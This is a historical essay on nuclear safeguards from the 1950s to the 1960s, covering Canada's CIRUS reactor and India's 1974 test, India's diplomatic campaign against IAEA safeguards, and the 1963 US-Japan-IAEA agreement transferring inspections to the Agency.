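Canada did become stricter. In a telegram catalogued as *Page 132 from FCO 371_149472* (2023), Canadian diplomats told the French foreign ministry that any Canadian firm bidding to build power stations in India would have to include adequate bilateral safeguards. They wanted every potential supplier to do the same. The matter was urgent because by July 1960 British diplomats were in Washington discussing India's attempts to buy power reactors without safeguards, according to the State Department (1960). Canada sold India a power reactor for Rajasthan in 1963 on tighter terms, and in 1971 the two governments had the IAEA take over the checks there, though CIRUS stayed outside the IAEA's system. In the 1971 agreement with India and the IAEA, Canada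 also promised to use the nuclear material in its own Douglas Point power station only for peaceful purposes.

### Plutonium for the 1974 test

CIRUS started up in July 1960, and India formally opened it in January 1961, according to Statistics Canada. It could make between 6.6 and 10.5 kilograms of plutonium a year, depending on how steadily it ran, by Dawn's figures. India also needed a plant to extract the plutonium from the used fuel, and one opened at Trombay in 1964. *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb* (Richelson, 2006) cites an October 1965 American intelligence estimate in which analysts noted that India might describe an underground test as peaceful.

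Canadian inspectors did visit the reactor. Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s* (2022) reports that they came away unsettled in June 1968 by data suggesting that India was moving towards a nuclear device. Because India kept the records, it could easily stop releasing figures on its plutonium production, and it did so around the autumn of 1970. According to the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011), Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, then warned India not to use Canadian plutonium in any nuclear device. In November 1970 the United States told India that it could not distinguish a "peaceful" explosion from a weapons test. The National Security Archive notes that India insisted on its freedom to use nuclear technology for any peaceful purpose, including explosives. Gray, who was less worried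 than his colleagues, told American diplomats in 1972 that there was no chance of a test while Prime Minister Indira Gandhi and her atomic energy chief, Homi Sethna, were in office.

Both were in office on 18 May 1974, when India exploded a nuclear device in the Rajasthan desert and called it peaceful. A cable from the American embassy in Ottawa to the State Department (1974) gives a Canadian estimate that the Trombay reactor had by then made 50 to 100 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium. At Wershof's figure of 10 kilograms a bomb, that was enough for five to ten bombs. A senior official of Gray's company now remembered that in about 1968 he had overheard a researcher at Trombay and someone from India's defence ministry discussing the electrical conductivity of fine gold wire, which bomb designers use in detonators.

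Better inspection might have given a clearer warning, but it probably would not have prevented the test. India did not need to divert the plutonium in secret, because it claimed that the explosion was within its promise of peaceful use, and neither supplier's original terms defined "peaceful purposes" in a way that ruled this out. The suppliers also lacked a good way to penalise a breach. India could make its own fuel, so cutting off Canadian fuel would not have stopped the reactor. A right to recall the heavy water would have been a more serious threat, at least until India could replace it, but the conditions the Atomic Energy Commission approved in 1956 did not include such a right.

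Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India after the test. The United States was slower to acknowledge its part, although the test later disrupted American fuel supplies to India's Tarapur power station. In June, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger privately told Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards on the heavy water had been "lousy", according to the Digital Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation, 'Indian Nuclear Explosion; World Food Conference; Pacific Coast Tankers'* (1974). In August, the Atomic Energy Commission's *Staff Paper on NSSM 156* (1974) urged the government to raise the matter with India, because the American note of November 1970 had named both CIRUS and the heavy water. Yet in May, the day after the test, the same commission had telephoned a Senate aide to say that officially the United States had nothing to do with the reactor or the explosion, Anderson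 recounts. It took the aide two years to find out that this was false. Officials searched Washington without success for proof that the heavy water was American, and eventually found it in a cupboard at their embassy in Delhi.

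## India, 1956–1961: the argument that safeguards discriminate

While India was settling the terms for CIRUS privately with Canada, it was publicly opposing the safeguards that the IAEA planned to attach to its help. Over five years, Bhabha and other Indian officials built a much fuller case against safeguards than anyone had made in Japan, and they directed it mainly at the IAEA. They also disliked American bilateral safeguards, but there is little sign that they wanted the IAEA to take those over.

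### The 1956 conference on the Statute

India joined the group that was drafting the Agency's Statute in February 1956. According to Fischer, its delegates wanted to postpone the subject of safeguards until the Agency was running and could settle them with one government at a time. They persuaded the group to limit the Agency's rights to those "relevant to the project or arrangement", but got little else. In April India voted for the draft while reserving its position on parts of the safeguards article. It took up those points again at the conference that opened in New York on 20 September. Safeguards filled about half of the debates there, and Bechhoefer and Stein write that almost all of the argument about them concerned three Indian demands:

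- The agreement for each project should settle which safeguards applied, even if they fell short of the list in the Statute.
- Governments should account only for the fissionable material they received. This would have left out natural uranium, and also the plutonium that a reactor makes from it.
- Governments should be free to keep that plutonium for later peaceful use, under safeguards, without the Agency deciding what happened to it.

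India never turned its case-by-case proposal into an amendment, but Ceylon, Egypt and Indonesia co-sponsored its amendments on accounting and plutonium. France also wanted natural uranium left out. The Soviet delegate went further than India, saying that a promise of peaceful use and regular reports were enough, and that inspection would be meaningful only if all states gave up nuclear weapons and the suppliers opened their own plants. In Washington, members of the Atomic Energy Commission heard that India was trying to "undermine and weaken" the safeguards. Their chairman, Lewis Strauss, thought the United States had conceded enough in the spring and asked for a letter urging its delegation to hold firm. The rules of procedure helped the United States, because any amendment needed two-thirds of the votes.

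Bhabha's strongest objection concerned plutonium. The draft gave the Agency the power to authorise each use a state made of plutonium from an Agency project. He complained that "23 gentlemen in Vienna", the members of the Board of Governors, could dominate the states that took the Agency's help, and might withhold material a country needed for political or economic reasons unrelated to weapons. India would have had some influence, since it had devised a formula for choosing the Board that gave it an almost permanent seat, but it would have held only one of the 23 seats. The Americans replied that hardly anyone could yet use plutonium for peaceful purposes, so a right to keep it would leave stocks of bomb material in many parts of the world.

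The French and Swiss delegations worked out a compromise that kept natural uranium in the accounts. A state could keep as much plutonium as it could use for research or "in reactors, existing or under construction", and had to deposit the rest with the Agency until it had a use for it. Gerard Smith, a State Department official at the conference, wrote in his confidential notes, *Observations on the IAEA Conference* (1956), that the Agency had lost only the power to reject a project because it disapproved of the design, while the Statute now banned stockpiling outright. The new wording suited India badly because Bhabha wanted to save plutonium for breeder reactors that India had not begun to build, and the Agency could have required India to hand over that plutonium at any plant under its safeguards.

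India also opposed the principle of "pursuit", by which safeguards follow nuclear material from one generation to the next. Bhabha argued that a country that started its nuclear programme with the Agency's help would never be free of inspection. India eventually accepted the principle, along with accounting for natural uranium, but only provisionally, until East and West agreed on disarmament or it became clear that they would not.

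India also suggested that the Agency refuse help to any country with a nuclear weapons programme, because supplies for its civil reactors would free its own uranium for bombs. The reasoning was sound, but no other delegation took up the suggestion. Thailand, probably inspired by the United States, proposed that any state be allowed to ask the Agency to inspect that state's nuclear activities. Fischer writes that some delegates thought this naive, because no sensible government would inflict safeguards on itself. The conference accepted the proposal anyway, and it later gave the United States a way to answer India's complaint.

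The inspectors' sweeping powers of access caused little argument, though Bechhoefer and Stein expected trouble when the Agency used them. They also thought that some countries with American agreements might prefer international inspectors to American ones. Smith, however, gathered from the delegates that friendly governments expected bilateral deals to be much quicker than projects under a board of 23 countries, and that India looked forward to a day, "not far off", when it would need no outside help.

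### India and the Agency, 1958–1959

Bhabha still disliked the Agency after it was set up. In June 1958, Dutt recorded Bhabha's view that it had done no useful work and that its director general, Sterling Cole, was even worse than expected (Dutt 1958, *Letter, Indian Foreign Secretary Subimal Dutt to Deputy Secretary*). Bhabha wanted to turn it into a branch office of the United Nations. Other developing countries also wanted close ties to the UN, where their votes counted for more than they did on the Agency's Board. So Bhabha disliked the Agency partly because of who ran it, and he might have accepted a different international body more readily.

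Later that month India asked the Board to postpone setting up a safeguards division. The Soviet Union, its allies, Egypt and Indonesia supported the proposal, which lost by 17 votes to 6. Soviet support became firmer after the United States allowed Euratom to run its own safeguards. Fischer thinks this was a turning point. Moscow had hoped that Agency inspectors would give it some view of the West German nuclear industry, and without that it had no reason to help build the system. The Euratom deal also showed India that the United States would let a group of rich recipients inspect themselves.

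By the end of 1959 the argument had a practical side, because India was planning to buy a large nuclear power station. The British Embassy's *Safeguards* (1959) told the State Department that Britain could not promise to keep its safeguards policy unless every leading supplier, including the Soviet Union, refrained from large exports without safeguards. The embassy enclosed a record of talks in New York that autumn between the British physicist John Cockcroft, the American physicist Isidor Rabi and the Soviet atomic official Vasily Emelyanov. Emelyanov said that India could probably build a power station without help, so it would have to accept safeguards voluntarily or not at all. He saw no need for checks on a reactor unless the country also had a plant to separate plutonium. Cockcroft thought Emelyanov did not know that India intended to build such a plant.

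### The note of March 1960

On 24 March 1960 the United States asked India to support a draft safeguards system that the Agency's Board was about to discuss. India refused four days later, in a note that the American embassy in New Delhi forwarded to the State Department (1960). The embassy doubted that more argument would persuade India, but asked Washington for precise answers to India's points.

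The Indian government first objected that the controls applied unequally. Under the Statute, they covered only countries that sought the Agency's aid, which were necessarily the less industrialised ones, and left the advanced countries free. India considered this contrary to the United Nations Charter. It held that the only proper system would bind every nation equally, and thought the great powers were now closer to accepting one because they were negotiating a nuclear test ban with worldwide inspection.

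This accurately described the Statute, but importers and poor countries were not the same group. Japan, an industrial country, had been the first to accept the Agency's safeguards. There was also an obvious reason to treat states differently. The safeguards were meant to stop more countries from getting the bomb, and inspecting an American power station would not help with that. India's 1956 argument is a partial reply, because a nuclear power that kept its civil plants out of the system could move material freely between them and its weapons programme.

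India then argued that fissionable material was the "life blood of the future economy of many states", and that countries that had recently escaped colonial rule naturally feared losing their independence if outsiders controlled their power supply. These countries would need proof that this would not happen, India said, and the great powers could provide it only by accepting the same inspection system themselves, whether or not they received aid.

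This is the best part of the note, because it gives a reason to inspect the suppliers even if inspectors find nothing. If American power stations ran normally under the Agency's rules, other countries could see that inspectors did not slow the work or take commercial secrets. American officials would also have a reason to keep the rules light. But equal inspection would not have removed the danger that India described, because a supplier could still cut off fuel to a country that depended on it.

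The government then asked for exemptions from safeguards for reactors and other equipment, which it called hardware. It argued that controlling this equipment would be impractical because many firms now sold it, and that manufacturers wanted a return on their investment. India also argued that a reactor alone could not give a country the bomb. The country would also need a steady supply of nuclear material and considerable industrial skill, and with that much skill it could build its own reactors. Controls on hardware would therefore burden backward countries and hardly affect advanced ones.

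Emelyanov's opinion gives this some support, and India was training its own engineers to make fuel and planning its own separation plant. But importing a reactor, as India was doing with CIRUS, still saves years for a country that could eventually build one. India was also wrong to treat the reactor and the supply of material as separate, because whoever sells a natural-uranium reactor is also selling a source of plutonium.

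India wanted the same exemption for source material, with only a promise that the buyer would use it peacefully. It pointed out that some countries freely supplied large amounts of uranium to others for military purposes, and said it could not accept controls on sales for peaceful ones. The complaint was fair, since Canadian and Belgian uranium had gone into American bombs. India also warned that buyers facing onerous conditions would develop their own deposits, even at a higher cost, and Wershof had cited India itself as an example of this in 1958.

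Until a universal system was ready, India would accept safeguards on special fissionable material. States could receive reasonable amounts of it without restrictions, and would accept accounting and inspection above that level. This concession covered little that India was likely to import. An Indian government could have bought a reactor without safeguards, fuelled it with natural uranium supplied on the strength of a promise, and extracted the plutonium in its own plant. Inspectors would have checked only imported enriched uranium or plutonium, and British officials believed that India was looking for a power reactor that needed neither.

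Near the end the government added that a country that was determined to have a weapon and knew how to build one would not be deterred by the cost of making its own material. That is probably true of a very determined government. But if it were a sufficient objection to safeguards, it would apply equally to those India was prepared to accept and to the universal system it said it wanted. Safeguards of either kind could at most deter a government that had not yet decided to build a weapon.

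### Britain looks for a way out

Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, appealed to Nehru personally at that year's Commonwealth conference to accept safeguards on India's reactors. Nehru replied with a long memorandum. He rejected both bilateral and IAEA safeguards as discriminatory and onerous, and repeated the exemptions in the March note. He also made clear that India thought accepting safeguards would damage its international prestige.

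On 12 July 1960 Viscount Hood of the British embassy raised the problem with Philip Farley, who handled atomic energy at the State Department. *Atomic Energy Safeguards Problems Raised by Activities of India* (1960) records the British analysis. India might invite tenders in August for a station of about 300 megawatts, and British firms would want to know at once whether safeguards applied. They needed the work because Britain had just cut its own nuclear power programme. The Soviet Union had publicly said it would not require safeguards on a reactor for India, and France would not commit itself. American officials had heard similar reports, according to Lay, that Moscow would offer India a large reactor on attractive credit terms with "no strings attached". Hood expected an angry reaction at home if Britain's rules lost it a Commonwealth market to the Russians or the French, and he also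 worried about Soviet influence over the Indian economy.

The British had considered four courses:

- Britain and the United States could stand firm and require safeguards on any sale.
- They could let their firms bid without safeguards where the political and economic stakes were high, as in India, and rely on a promise of peaceful use.
- They could drop bilateral safeguards at the outset if India promised to accept the Agency's rules once these were complete.
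- Britain could accept inspection in return. It would open to inspectors the plutonium it recovered from fuel supplied to India, or set aside an equal amount for peaceful use under safeguards.

Hood had little hope for either compromise. Nehru's memorandum made it unlikely that India would promise to accept future Agency rules, and the British thought India would almost certainly reject reciprocal inspection too. Farley tended to agree, and said the United States had also considered a reciprocal arrangement.

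Unfortunately, they judged this without asking, though the offer would have been a good test of India's sincerity. If India mainly resented one-sided controls, it had some reason to welcome inspections of British plutonium. It could also have refused in good faith, since Britain would have allowed inspections only of the plutonium connected with India, and not of British weapons plants. More fundamentally, Hood wondered whether safeguards were only a holding operation without some prospect of disarmament, and whether keeping them was worth the risk of losing the Indian market to the Soviet Union.

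Farley did not want to give up safeguards before the IAEA's General Conference in September, where he hoped a clear majority would put pressure on India. But American officials believed that India considered IAEA safeguards "even less desirable than bilateral safeguards". If they were right, transferring inspections to the IAEA could not have been a concession to India.

Farley gave no reason for this preference, but some are easy to guess. India had bargained Canada down to self-inspection at CIRUS, and could hope to play suppliers off against each other again. It had much less room to bargain over a general rule that most of the Board supported. A bilateral agreement also covered only one deal, while accepting the Agency's system would have meant endorsing a principle that India had attacked since 1956. Bhabha's low opinion of the Agency probably made its system even less appealing. But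 Farley was describing India's view second-hand, and Nehru's memorandum opposed both kinds of safeguards.

British ministers later decided to insist on safeguards and told India, their allies and the British firms. According to *Page 44 from FCO 371_149472* (2023), Bhabha then asked whether this would make some firms less willing to bid. Privately, he saw merit in safeguards on fissile material but questioned them on hardware, which was also India's public position. The British official answered that Britain would keep safeguards on both.

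Britain still needed France to do the same. *Pages 38-40 from FCO 371_149472* (2023), which summarises a telegram from Paris, describes a hostile conversation with de Rose, who was in charge of nuclear matters at the French foreign ministry. He asked why France should take on the obligations of the nuclear club when the other members denied it the privileges. The British warned that they might not apply safeguards themselves if France did not. De Rose admitted that the Western allies had a common interest, but would not commit his government or say when it would decide. American diplomats got a similar answer, according to *Pages 76-77 from FCO 371_149472* (2023). France was a supplier, but its complaint about unequal treatment was close to the one that made India refuse inspection. France's complaint also made it easier for India to find a seller that would not require inspection.

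### Four American reactors and a vote in Vienna

The Board had provisionally approved the Agency's draft system in April 1960 by 16 votes to none, with the three Soviet-bloc members, India and Ceylon abstaining. According to the State Department, several states that expected to import nuclear goods voted in favour, including Japan, Brazil, Mexico and the Philippines. So India did not speak for recipients as a whole. A telegram to the State Department records that the Board then agreed, with only Canada voting against, to send the text to the General Conference, although the Statute did not require it. This gave India a second chance to defeat the system, in a much larger body.

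The draft was milder than India's language suggests. It covered only reactors with a thermal output below 100 megawatts, the material in them, and small research facilities. Stocks of natural uranium below ten tonnes needed no routine inspections, and some very small reactors were exempt altogether. American officials had argued for at least nominal checks on every reactor and lost. The power station India was planning to buy was well above the 100-megawatt limit, so the system would not have covered it.

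At the conference, which opened on 20 September 1960, AEC chairman John McCone announced that the United States would place three research reactors and one power reactor of its own under the Agency's safeguards. The offer was something like the proof India had asked for in March, since the United States received no aid from the Agency and had no duty to accept inspection. But the United States had picked the reactors itself, and its weapons plants stayed closed to inspectors. Farley had warned in July that any offer would have to be modest and that India could attack it for that reason.

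The offer did not persuade India. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Report of the United States Delegation* (1961) describes how India and the Soviet bloc again attacked safeguards as discriminatory and an infringement of sovereignty. The Soviet delegates added that the West wanted to use the Agency to supervise other countries' science. The United States and 14 other countries asked the conference to take note of the draft and let the Board go ahead. Austria, Sweden and Switzerland added a line saying the Agency would apply the rules without discrimination. That line promised equal treatment among the states under safeguards but did not address India's complaint about the suppliers.

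India wrote an alternative and submitted it with Afghanistan, Burma, Ceylon and Indonesia. Every recipient would promise peaceful use. Recipients of more than a certain amount of special fissionable material would also submit accounts, and recipients of material of weapon strength would negotiate an inspection schedule. In each case the Agency would consider whether the recipient had the technology and industry to divert the material. This last condition was reasonable but odd for India to propose, because India had more nuclear expertise than its co-sponsors and was planning a separation plant. Under its own rule, it should have expected the closest inspection of the five.

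The American delegation persuaded a committee to shelve the Indian text; the count was 35 to 21 against putting it to a vote. The same committee had approved the Western resolution by 44 to 14, so some delegations were willing to consider India's text without opposing the safeguards. The full conference passed the Western resolution by 43 votes to 19, with Ethiopia and Tunisia abstaining. Eight of the 19 opponents were from the Soviet bloc. The other 11 were Afghanistan, Burma, Ceylon, Cuba, Ghana, India, Indonesia, Iraq, Morocco, Yugoslavia and the United Arab Republic, a union of Egypt and Syria.

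The Board adopted the system on 31 January 1961, over Indian and Soviet opposition and with lukewarm support from France. The recipients did better in June, when the Board adopted rules for the inspectors. Each state could refuse an inspector, or withdraw its approval of one later, though the director general could take repeated refusals to the Board. Except after a serious incident, the Agency had to give at least a week's notice and say who the inspectors were and what they would look at. The state could choose the inspectors' point of entry and route, and could send its own officials with them.

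These rules met much of the sovereignty objection. Japan's 1958 agreement with the United States, for comparison, gave Japan no right to refuse an American inspector. India was only partly responsible for the rules, because many Board members disliked the idea of foreigners walking around their most advanced laboratories. Fischer adds that they disliked it more because the nuclear powers, the Euratom countries and the Soviet Union's European allies would be exempt. In 1963 the Board extended the system to reactors of any size, and India did not object, perhaps because it was by then buying power reactors that would come with safeguards.

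### Plutonium under India's own control

Bhabha (1960), in *Note, Homi Bhabha to Shri Y. D. Gundevia*, gave Nehru a reason to avoid safeguards, one that India had left out of its note to Washington. He wrote to Gundevia on 2 September 1960, less than three weeks before the conference in Vienna. He argued that people would doubt India's peaceful intentions as long as it had no plutonium, or only plutonium under foreign or international safeguards. India needed plutonium "entirely within our own sole control" to show the world that it could make bombs and had chosen not to. Bhabha also said that the next stage of India's power programme needed the plutonium, and that having it would raise India's prestige abroad. Nehru passed the note to the Planning Commission two days later.

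The usual argument for safeguards is that inspectors can confirm a country's good behaviour. Bhabha believed that restraint under inspection proved nothing, because the country had no choice. His objection has some merit, but other governments could not know that India's plutonium was still in storage unless someone they trusted could go and count it. Without inspection, the only evidence of India's restraint would be that it had not yet tested a bomb.

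The note is strong evidence that India was protecting an option to build weapons, whatever Bhabha and Nehru then meant to do with it. It also fits India's conduct since 1956. Indian delegates had fought hardest over the right to keep plutonium, and the exemptions they asked for in 1960 would have left the natural-uranium route to plutonium uninspected. The note also helps explain why Bhabha disliked international safeguards. If he wanted plutonium that no outsider controlled, an international inspector was no better than an American one, and probably harder to bargain with.

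There are reasons to think India's argument was about more than this. India did plan to build breeder reactors, which needed a stock of plutonium that the 1956 compromise would have made hard to keep. In a confidential note, with no foreign audience to impress, Bhabha told Nehru that India should not turn the plutonium into bombs. India also said throughout that it would accept a universal system. It risked little by promising this, because nobody expected the great powers to agree to such a system, but keeping the promise would have demanded a lot of India if they had.

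It's hard to tell from India's own statements which of these motives applied, because a government that wanted the bomb and a government that resented unequal treatment would both have refused the draft system. The votes in Vienna are more useful evidence about the argument itself. Afghanistan, Burma and Ceylon voted against the safeguards even though they had no plutonium, no prospect of making any, and therefore no weapons option to protect. Some of their support was probably due to loyalty to India or distrust of the West.

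## The United States and Japan, 1961–1963: handing inspections to the IAEA

In January 1961, the month the Kennedy administration took office, the IAEA's Board adopted the safeguards system that India had opposed. Suppliers now had common rules that the Agency could apply. Over the next two years, the administration decided that the Agency should inspect American reactors and fuel abroad in place of American officials. In September 1963, Japan signed the first agreement transferring these inspections to the Agency.

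The Agency's founders had expected it to supply much of the world's reactor fuel and to inspect whatever it supplied. By July 1962, after five years, it had approved requests for fuel from only six countries. Most governments went directly to the United States instead, and American officials had not tried very hard to send them to the Agency. To inspect more than a few small reactors, the Agency would have to inspect goods that other governments had supplied.

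### The Smyth report

In the autumn of 1961 Harlan Cleveland, the assistant secretary of state for international organisations, appointed a committee to review American policy towards the Agency. Its chairman was the physicist Henry Smyth, a former AEC commissioner and the American representative in Vienna. The committee's report, dated 19 May 1962, is an appendix to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *United States Policy Toward the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1962), the record of a congressional hearing that August. Smyth's committee was probably sympathetic to the Agency from the start, since another member had been scientific adviser to the American mission in Vienna and a third had been an assistant to the Agency's director general.

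The committee recommended that the United States treat the Agency as its most effective means of promoting peaceful nuclear energy. It wanted the government to transfer activities under existing bilateral agreements to the Agency "wherever practical". It thought that large nuclear power stations could compete by 1966 or 1967 in places where coal and oil were expensive, though one member, Philip Sporn, told Congress that he would have toned this forecast down slightly. Many more countries would then have reactors that made large amounts of plutonium.

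The committee's most urgent argument was about uranium. In the mid-1950s American planners had assumed that uranium would stay scarce and therefore easy to control. By 1962 the world could produce more than its reactors and weapons programmes were likely to need. Some producers believed they were losing sales because of safeguards, though the committee doubted this. It feared that the producers' governments would drop safeguards whenever a customer refused to accept them, and that the whole system might break down within a few years.

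Sterling Cole, who had stepped down as the IAEA's director general the year before, told Congress how competition among suppliers would weaken safeguards. One supplier would promise to keep its safeguards but assure the buyer that they would be nominal. Others would have to match the offer, and soon the safeguards would mean nothing. If a single body inspected everyone under the same rules, suppliers could not compete by offering lighter inspections. This would work only if every important supplier joined, since one that stayed out could still sell uranium without inspections.

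The committee also thought that using the Agency would relieve the United States of some of the burden of running safeguards. David Toll, the Joint Committee's counsel, said at the hearing that the United States paid for its own inspectors, while the majority view in Vienna was that the Agency should pay for inspections it took over from suppliers. The saving would have been small. Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* puts the Agency's whole safeguards budget in 1965 at $354,000, and the United States was paying about 32 percent of the regular budget in 1962. Even if the United States would otherwise have done all the Agency's inspections itself at the same cost, paying that share instead would have saved it at most about $240,000 a year. The burden would have grown as countries built power stations, but money was probably not a major reason for the change in 1962.

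Only one of the committee's arguments relied on what recipients wanted. It wrote that many nations preferred to get help through the Agency because dealing with a major nuclear power could carry a "flavor of paternalism" and a hint of dependence. It added that new states were proud of their membership and wanted to negotiate as equals.

The passage is about aid, and describes governments that did not want to be seen asking Washington for a reactor, though people often have this kind of evidence in mind when they say that recipients resented American inspectors. On inspection, the committee reported resistance to the Agency's own system. It thought the required reports and accounts were little more than good management, but many countries found the inspections hard to accept for political reasons.

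### What officials told Congress

At the hearing on 2 August 1962, the Joint Committee's chairman, Chet Holifield, said that foreign governments often chose bilateral agreements themselves and were hard to steer towards the Agency. Smyth replied that this was "quite correct". Leland Haworth, an AEC commissioner who had helped draft the report, agreed that many countries trusted bilateral agreements more and preferred them. Less than three months earlier, Smyth had signed a report that said many nations preferred the Agency.

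Both statements could be true, because recipients differed. Holifield had heard that most countries hesitated to go through the Agency, but that some neutral ones feared being accused of sheltering under an "imperialistic cloak" if they dealt with the United States. Cole thought a single government could have reasons to prefer either. Foreign officials had told him they would personally rather deal with Washington, which was efficient, quick and generous, but that being beholden to any one government hurt them politically at home, so on balance they preferred the Agency.

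Cole was not a neutral witness, and he admitted that his evidence came only from conversation. He also weakened his case a few minutes later by asking Congress to subsidise reactor projects that went through the IAEA, on the grounds that governments would go there if it was to any extent cheaper. A government that could be swayed by a modest discount probably did not feel strongly about American paternalism.

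Representative Craig Hosmer of California worried about inspections in the United States. Under many agreements, used fuel came back to America, and the government processed it in the same plants that served its weapons programme. Hosmer asked how the United States could stop the Agency's inspectors from following the fuel into those plants. Smyth said this was a real difficulty and one reason for the words "wherever practical". He thought the difficulty would be temporary, because other countries would build processing plants, or American companies would build purely civil ones that inspectors could enter.

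Hosmer then suggested that the United States, if it led the world in peaceful nuclear energy, should be exempt from suspicion. Smyth replied that this was perfectly logical, but that governments did not always settle such questions by logic. Hosmer was making the sovereignty objection on behalf of American plants, and was asking for the kind of exemption that India had complained about. Smyth sympathized more with Hosmer's practical problem than with objections to inspection in general, which he said he had never really understood. He thought any prudent manager of a nuclear plant would want outsiders to check the records now and then.

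Toll asked Cleveland whether it would undercut the Agency if recipients preferred bilateral agreements and the United States left the choice to them. Cleveland answered that the United States did not intend to leave the choice to the other country. A recipient could go to another supplier, but the United States could attach whatever conditions it liked to its own help. He said this about India, which was then discussing an American power station and had voted against the Agency's safeguards.

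Cleveland also described "doctrinal progress". Officials had long assumed that the Agency could inspect only if it also supplied the fuel or the money. They now realised that the United States could keep supplying both under its own agreements and ask the Agency only to inspect. This made a transfer much easier for recipients to accept, because they would keep the quick and generous supplier that Cole's contacts had praised. It also suited Washington, which would keep its customers.

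### Persuasion or compulsion

From 1961 to early 1963, administration officials argued over how to get recipients to accept IAEA inspections in place of American ones. The United States had the means to compel them. Under Japan's 1958 agreement, if talks on this change failed, Japan could still have to return the fuel, the threat that had alarmed Japanese physicists in 1956. The United States could also refuse to renew an agreement when it expired, or refuse to sell more fuel.

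Forcing customers to accept Agency inspections was risky because the United States was no longer the only seller, and the uranium surplus the Smyth committee had described made it easier for an angry customer to buy elsewhere. In the winter of 1962–63 Smyth, AEC chairman Glenn Seaborg and State Department officials exchanged letters and memoranda on safeguards policy. The administration chose persuasion as a general rule because so many states had misgivings about the Agency's inspectors.

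It would hardly have needed this argument if recipients had been asking for the change. Fischer writes that every American bilateral partner except Japan "at first objected strenuously" to replacing American safeguards with the Agency's. They apparently preferred American inspectors, whom they knew and got on with, to unknown officials who might come from a hostile country. Fischer was writing more than thirty years later, and "every" may be too strong. But he had handled the Agency's external relations since 1957, so he was well placed to know and had no reason to exaggerate its unpopularity.

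Besides trying persuasion, the United States decided, according to Fischer, to insist on IAEA safeguards in all new or amended bilateral agreements, except those with Euratom. Many agreements were coming up for amendment and the partners still needed American fuel, so they gave in. *Safeguarding Atoms for Peace* reports, for example, that in about 1965 Brazil and Turkey got short extensions of their agreements in return for promising to accept IAEA inspectors by the time the extensions ran out. The United States thus pressed recipients much harder when they needed a new agreement than while an existing one was in force.

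Recipients' objections to American inspectors therefore explain little of the decision. If Washington had only wanted to please its customers, it would have kept its own inspectors almost everywhere except Japan. Its main reasons were to stop suppliers from undercutting one another and to have a system in place before countries built large numbers of power reactors. Both would have applied even if no recipient had complained. Haworth told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that if the world did not start with an international system, it would never be able to create one later.

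Recipients had an indirect influence. They disliked inspection by anyone, and the uranium surplus let them look for a supplier that asked for less. American officials therefore feared that suppliers would compete by offering looser terms, and wanted one inspector for everyone. India's bargaining with Canada over CIRUS is a good example of what they feared. Recipients' complaint about depending on a single power also helped a little, mainly by giving the United States an argument to use with neutral governments and by making Japan a willing first partner.

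### The agreement of 23 September 1963

Japan's transfer agreement is *Agreement Between the International Atomic Energy Agency, the Government of Japan* (IAEA, 1963). Smyth signed it for the United States in Vienna, and it took effect on 1 November. According to Fischer, it covered two larger reactors, one of them a demonstration power reactor, and eleven smaller reactors and critical facilities (assemblies for testing a chain reaction at very low power).

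The agreement relied on an inventory of safeguarded items. When American equipment or fuel arrived in Japan, the two governments normally had two weeks to notify the Agency. The Agency then added the shipment to the inventory, unless it told the governments within thirty days that it could not safeguard the shipment. Japan also had to report any plutonium produced in listed reactors or from listed fuel, and the Agency could check Japan's calculations. A plant that handled listed material came under safeguards for as long as the material was there, so the American principle of "pursuit" still applied under the new inspectors.

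For everything on the list, the Agency took over most of the rights American officials had held. It could review the design of a reactor, require records and regular reports, make routine inspections up to a maximum number, and make special inspections when necessary. It applied the rules of January 1961, which still left out large reactors and had no procedures for plants that reprocessed or fabricated fuel. Anything the Agency had no procedures for stayed under the 1958 agreement, and so under American safeguards.

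The United States agreed to suspend, rather than give up, its safeguards rights under Article IX of the 1958 agreement for items "while they are listed" in the inventory. If an item left the inventory but stayed in Japan, the American rights over it would revive. The transfer agreement was to last four years, and any of the three parties could end it sooner on six months' notice. If that happened, the inventory would lapse and American inspectors could return under the 1958 terms.

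This protected the United States against a failure by the Agency. It also meant that Japan could not use the transfer to escape inspection, because leaving the Agency's system would bring the American inspectors back. Japan did gain some choice, since it could give notice and return to American inspection if the Agency's inspectors turned out to be worse. But the United States had the same right to end the arrangement, and could do so without Japan's consent.

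This fallback had one gap. If the Board found that the Agency could not apply safeguards to an item, it would suspend them, but the agreement did not say that the item would come off the list. On a literal reading, neither the Agency nor the United States could then have inspected the item until someone ended or amended the agreement. The drafters probably expected the three parties to sort this out among themselves.

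The rest of the 1958 agreement stayed in force. The 1963 text implies, for instance, that Japan would still need American authorisation to send listed material to another country. The Japanese physicists had complained about this kind of control in 1956, and handing inspections to the IAEA did not remove it.

Enforcement also still depended on the supplier. Cole had told Congress that bilateral safeguards were weak because the United States could do little to a country it caught cheating except stop its help and complain. It would not send an army to seize the reactor. The Agency, he said, had a prescribed route to the UN Security Council and the World Court. Under the 1963 agreement, the Board would first tell the offending state to put things right. If the state did not, and was using listed items for a military purpose, the Board had to report it, and could cut off assistance or ask the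 supplying state to demand its goods back. The Board could also suspend the state's privileges as a member. A finding by an international board would have been harder to dismiss as American bullying, but the most serious penalty still required the United States to recall its fuel. The Security Council might well have deadlocked, since both superpowers had a veto.

Japan also got the United States to promise not to use for any military purpose the plutonium and other special fissionable material it received from safeguarded reactors and fuel in Japan, and to let the Agency verify this. Japanese critics had asked for a guarantee on surplus plutonium in 1958 and got a protocol, but this time an outside body would check US compliance.

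The promise brought back Hosmer's problem, because the Agency could not verify it without following the plutonium to the United States. The negotiators solved this by letting the United States substitute its own nuclear material. When Japanese material went into an American plant that was closed to inspectors, the United States could put at least as much of its own under safeguards somewhere else. The inspectors would have access to the substitute at all times and would not need to enter the plant. The Agency agreed in advance to give any approvals this required.

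Plutonium is interchangeable for most purposes, so this was a fair way to check that Japan's reactors were not adding to the American stock available for weapons. The substitute could not be material already under safeguards, so the United States could not count the same plutonium twice. In 1960 Britain had considered offering India a similar arrangement but assumed India would refuse. For Japan, the arrangement turned a general complaint about one-sided controls into a specific duty on the supplier. The duty was still small, because it applied only to material from Japan, and the American weapons programme stayed closed to inspectors.

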